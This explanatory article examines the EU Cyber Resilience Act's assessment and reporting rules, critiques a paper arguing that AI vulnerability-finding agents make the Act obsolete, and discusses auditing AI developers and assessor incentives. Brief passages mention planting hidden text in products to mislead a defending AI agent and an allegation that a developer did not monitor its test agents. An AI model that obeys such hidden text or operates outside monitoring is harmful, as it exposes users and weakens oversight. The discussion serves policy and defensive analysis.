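On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on applying the Cyber Resilience Act. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) suggests that authorities and outside assessors will still use it to interpret the Act consistently. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final version partly because it lowers the risk that a routine security fix brings a disproportionate compliance burden, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final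 Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The industry has an interest in lighter duties, but users benefit from this one too, because a manufacturer that faces a new assessment for every fix has a reason to delay fixes.

### Who assesses the product

Under the European Union law, most makers can assess their own products. The maker writes up its risk assessment and test results, declares that the product meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on European toys and kettles. Nobody outside the company has to examine the product first. The rules are stricter for products whose failure could endanger many others:

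| Kind of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mail program, photo app | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browser, password manager, operating system, router | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Important, class II | Firewall, intrusion detection system | An outside assessor, or an EU certification scheme where one exists |
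| Critical | Smartcard, smart meter gateway | As for class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

The Act calls an approved outside assessor a notified body. A notified body can either examine the product's design and a specimen, or approve the maker's whole system for developing and repairing products and then audit it periodically. Makers of open-source products in the two "important" classes may assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.

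Sorting products by function is sensible, but it puts the mail program that contains Larkspur in the group with the least outside scrutiny, even though anyone can send it a malicious file. The main deterrent for makers of such products is enforcement after the sale. Authorities can buy products under a false identity to inspect them, and can order a recall. The most serious breaches carry a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of worldwide turnover for companies whose turnover is above €600 million.

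### Reporting exploited flaws

Makers already have to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. This duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and covers products sold before the Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. They must also report severe security incidents. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, and the maker has to inform affected users.

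Under the Act, this duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in somebody's system without permission. Exploitation by researchers doesn't count, so most of the flaws that AI scans have found in Firefox and curl would not have to be reported. But if the PaperCut attacks had come a month later, the company would have had to send its first warning within a day of learning about them.

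Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting deadline. Makers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but the Commission's guidance confirms that they must report any they learn of, even after support has ended. A maker may therefore have to report attacks on a product it no longer has to repair, which still helps the product's owners because they can disconnect it.

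It is harder to check when a maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission counts a maker as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide also notes that the reporting platform doesn't yet record this date, so makers have to show it from their own records. A company that is slow to investigate complaints could gain several days before it has to report.

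### Open-source projects under the Act

Larkspur's volunteer maintainer has none of these duties. The European Union law covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially, and it exempts people who contribute code to projects that aren't their responsibility. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't make a project commercial, but charging more than cost for technical support can. That might affect curl, whose users can buy support contracts, depending on who sells the support and on what terms.

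Foundations and companies that give an open-source project long-term support can count as "stewards", with lighter duties. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop. Authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. Only a legal entity can be a steward, so the curl project doesn't qualify.

The company that sells the mail program is responsible for the copy of Larkspur inside it. If the company finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. Shared fixes could help projects that get many reports and few repairs, but duplicate reports could make their problem worse. If 1,000 companies scan Larkspur and find the same flaw, the maintainer could receive 1,000 reports, perhaps with 20 different fixes. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes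 for assessing open-source software, which could let those companies rely on one shared check.

### Do AI agents make the Act obsolete?

*Certifying Ghosts*, published in July 2026, argues that AI agents have undermined the Act before most of it applies. Its only author, Mayoral-Vilches, presents a product from his own company, Alias Robotics, as a remedy. He accepts that the Act requires a process and does not promise flawless products, but he thinks the process works only if four assumptions hold: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, exploitation is rare enough to notice, and repairs keep pace with discovery.

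AI has weakened the assumption that finding flaws takes scarce skill. Even fairly weak agents find many flaws if they are cheap enough to run all the time. In one benchmark cited by Mayoral-Vilches, the best agents succeeded on only about 20% of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, but the tests also turned up 34 unknown ones. He believes the Act can cope with this because it lets makers deal with the most dangerous flaws first and document their reasons.

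His appendix casts doubt on that answer. He found that, among 1,632 exploited flaws, those with the highest predicted chance of exploitation were exploited later than the others, and he concludes that the usual scores can't guide priorities. But such scores are mainly meant to separate the flaws attackers will use from the far larger number they won't, and a dataset of only exploited flaws can't show how well they do that.

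Mayoral-Vilches's argument is strongest on whether a maker can know a product's flaws at the time of sale. A security camera could go on sale with no known exploitable flaw, and a week later an AI agent could find one for around $100 per attempt. The camera hasn't changed, but its CE mark now gives buyers much less reason for confidence. He writes that only a substantial modification of the product triggers a new assessment, so a better attack tool does not.

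The paper is wrong to say that the Act has no mechanism for taking account of attackers' growing abilities. Throughout the support period, the maker must keep testing the product, update its risk assessment, and correct or recall the product if the maker has reason to believe it no longer meets the requirements. A notified body that has examined a product's design must follow changes in the state of the art and investigate when the design may no longer comply. Authorities can also act against a product that meets every requirement but still presents a significant risk, for example to people's health.

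The weakness is that people outside the company check little of this. Most manufacturers assess their own compliance, the Act doesn't specify how often "regular" tests must happen, and the CE mark doesn't show when the last test was done.

Mayoral-Vilches also expects the reporting duty to break down, because automated exploitation will either be everywhere or leave too little trace. But constant probing wouldn't meet the Act's definition of exploitation, and automation can leave plenty of evidence, as it did in the PaperCut attacks, whose victims GreyNoise was able to count. Attacks that nobody notices do go unreported, but that was true before AI too. The 24-hour deadline is too slow to help the first victims of a campaign as fast as the PaperCut one, but it can still help those the attacker reaches the following week.

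The claim that repairs can't keep pace rests on a public dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities paired with exploits. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches notes that most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed, and that attackers exploit fewer than 1% of published flaws. He also checked the trend against the EU's vulnerability database, but 1,628 of the 1,632 exploited flaws there are also in the American catalogue, so the check is hardly independent.

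The most recent figures probably exaggerate the fall. When he collected the data in July 2026, flaws from 2025 had been public for 18 months at most, so the figures leave out any that attackers first exploit later. This can't explain the whole trend, because the 2023 flaws had been public for at least two and a half years.

It also doesn't follow that the race is "unwinnable". In the latest data he cites, attackers had used 54% of the exploited flaws by the day of disclosure and 58% within 24 hours. For the other 42%, owners had more than a day's warning before the first known attack. Even when attackers strike first, they don't reach every machine at once, so an update still protects the rest.

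### An AI agent as the assessor

Mayoral-Vilches proposes replacing the one-off assessment with a continuous one. Under human supervision, an AI agent would keep attacking the product with current methods and report the vulnerabilities it finds for repair. The certificate would show that the product is enrolled in this process. He also wants the EU to maintain a description of what attackers can currently do and to require a new assessment when their abilities change substantially.

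Testing more often helps, up to a point. Suppose a new technique makes a flaw findable on a random day of the year, the maker fixes it as soon as a test reveals it, and owners take another 43 days, the median in Verizon's survey, to install the fix.

| Interval between tests | Average wait for the test | Total with installation |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 183 days | 226 days |
| One month | 15 days | 58 days |
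| One week | 3.5 days | 46.5 days |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 43 days |

Testing weekly captures nearly all of the benefit, and beyond that it makes more sense to work on installation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, weekly tests would cost about $8,700 a year, plus the cost of checking the findings.

Somebody would also have to certify the agent. If it finds 90% of exploitable flaws, a product with one flaw has a 10% chance of passing, and running the agent again may not help because it may keep missing the same flaw. An independent laboratory could measure the agent's success rate by planting 100 flaws in test products and keeping them secret from the agent's maker. If the agent found 90, its true rate for flaws of that kind would probably be between 84% and 96%. The laboratory would need to repeat the test with new flaws whenever the underlying model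 changed. It should also try to mislead the agent with text hidden in a product, since Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that a defending agent is itself a target.

The Act's independence rules would hinder the simplest version of his plan, because a notified body can't supply or maintain the products it assesses. An agent that finds a product's flaws, helps repair them and then vouches for the result would be assessing its own work. Alias Robotics, for instance, shouldn't certify a robot that its software defends. The assessing agent should come from another company and preferably use a different model, so that it doesn't miss the same flaws.

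If the agent ran on a hosted model, an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks would interrupt every product assessment that relied on it. The rules would have to specify whether the affected products' certificates lapse. Approving a second agent would be better than allowing a long grace period.

### Auditing AI developers

American states have instead focused on the auditors of AI companies. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by auditors. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers a defence in court if their models caused harm. Illinois's SB 315 is about requiring audits.

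Registration makes auditors easier to identify and remove, but it doesn't show that they audit well. Compulsory audits guarantee auditors customers, which makes quality checks more important. Legal protection for certified developers, as in the original SB 813, is the riskiest of these ideas because it gives developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

Audits of this kind mostly examine a developer's safety practices, such as whether someone monitors its test agents and can stop them. In a product security test, testers try to break into the product. California alleges that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its test agents properly. If so, a competent auditor there might have noticed before July, but the same audit wouldn't have found the two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing.

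Existing standards for AI also cover management more than resistance to attack. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Accredited auditors can certify an organisation against it, as they can against ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework and a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Both are voluntary guidance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against them. None of these documents sets a maximum success rate for attacks, so a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an assistant that is easy to deceive.

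The maker of a high-risk AI system can use its declaration under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to show that the system meets the security requirements of the AI Act. But the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, which cover matters such as access control and encryption, don't mention prompt injection.

A certificate for a model's resistance to attack would have to state how many attempts the testers made, what they could see and when they ran the tests. If 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 0.3%, but an attacker who makes many more attempts or adapts could still succeed.

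### Does certification reduce harm?

The best-known evidence on certification comes from Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which requires firewalls, secure settings, access controls, malware protection and timely software updates. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a set of questions. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's machines. Both certificates last a year. The British government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

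Self-selection could produce the same figure even if the certificate had no effect. Suppose 1% of careful organisations and 15% of careless ones make a claim each year. Suppose also that only careful organisations apply for the certificate, and that 80% of organisations without one are careless. The claim rate would then be 12.2% without the certificate and 1% with it, which is 92% lower.

That example assumes that careless organisations claim 15 times as often as careful ones, which is a large difference, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. The five protections very likely prevent attacks, particularly automated ones that look for machines without updates. But an organisation that had them before it applied gained little security from the certificate itself.

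A fairer test would offer free certification and help with the work to a randomly chosen half of a large group, then compare the two halves' insurance claims. If 2% of organisations normally make a claim each year and certification cut this to 1%, the test would need about 2,300 organisations in each half. If only half of those offered help took it up, the test would need nearly 11,000 in each half, because the difference in claims would be smaller. A government or a large insurer could run a test of this size, and the results would be far more useful than another comparison of volunteers with everyone else.

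### Who pays the assessor

Under the European Union law, the maker applies to a notified body "of its choice", so an assessor with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. If each of three assessors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad product, a maker that can try all three has a 49% chance of getting a certificate. The law blocks this by requiring makers to declare that they haven't made the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies to tell each other which certificates they have refused. But a maker can still go to the most lenient assessor first.

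The Act also requires assessors to be free from financial pressure, which is difficult to ensure while they depend on the companies they judge. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing who chooses and pays assessors works better than urging them to be independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

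A security regulator could copy most of this by assigning assessors, collecting their fees in a common fund and having a second team retest some approved products. Finding every flaw in a router is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so the retests would catch careless work more reliably than flaws that careful assessors missed. Publishing the assessors' reports, with details of unfixed flaws removed, would also help. A notified body currently needs the maker's agreement to publish its report.

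Assessment fees burden small companies most. If an outside assessment cost €20,000, a company selling 500 devices would pay €40 per device, and one selling 500,000 would pay four cents. The Act requires lower fees for small and medium-sized companies and lets the smaller ones use simpler paperwork. It also exempts the smaller ones from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, though not from fines for selling insecure products.

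For a small maker, updates are probably the longer-lasting expense. An engineer who works on them one day a week for five years spends about 260 days, more than a full working year. Part of that time goes on components also used in thousands of other products. If the makers of those products or a public fund paid for one thorough assessment of Larkspur, and for the maintainer's time to fix the problems it found, each maker would have less to test on its own.
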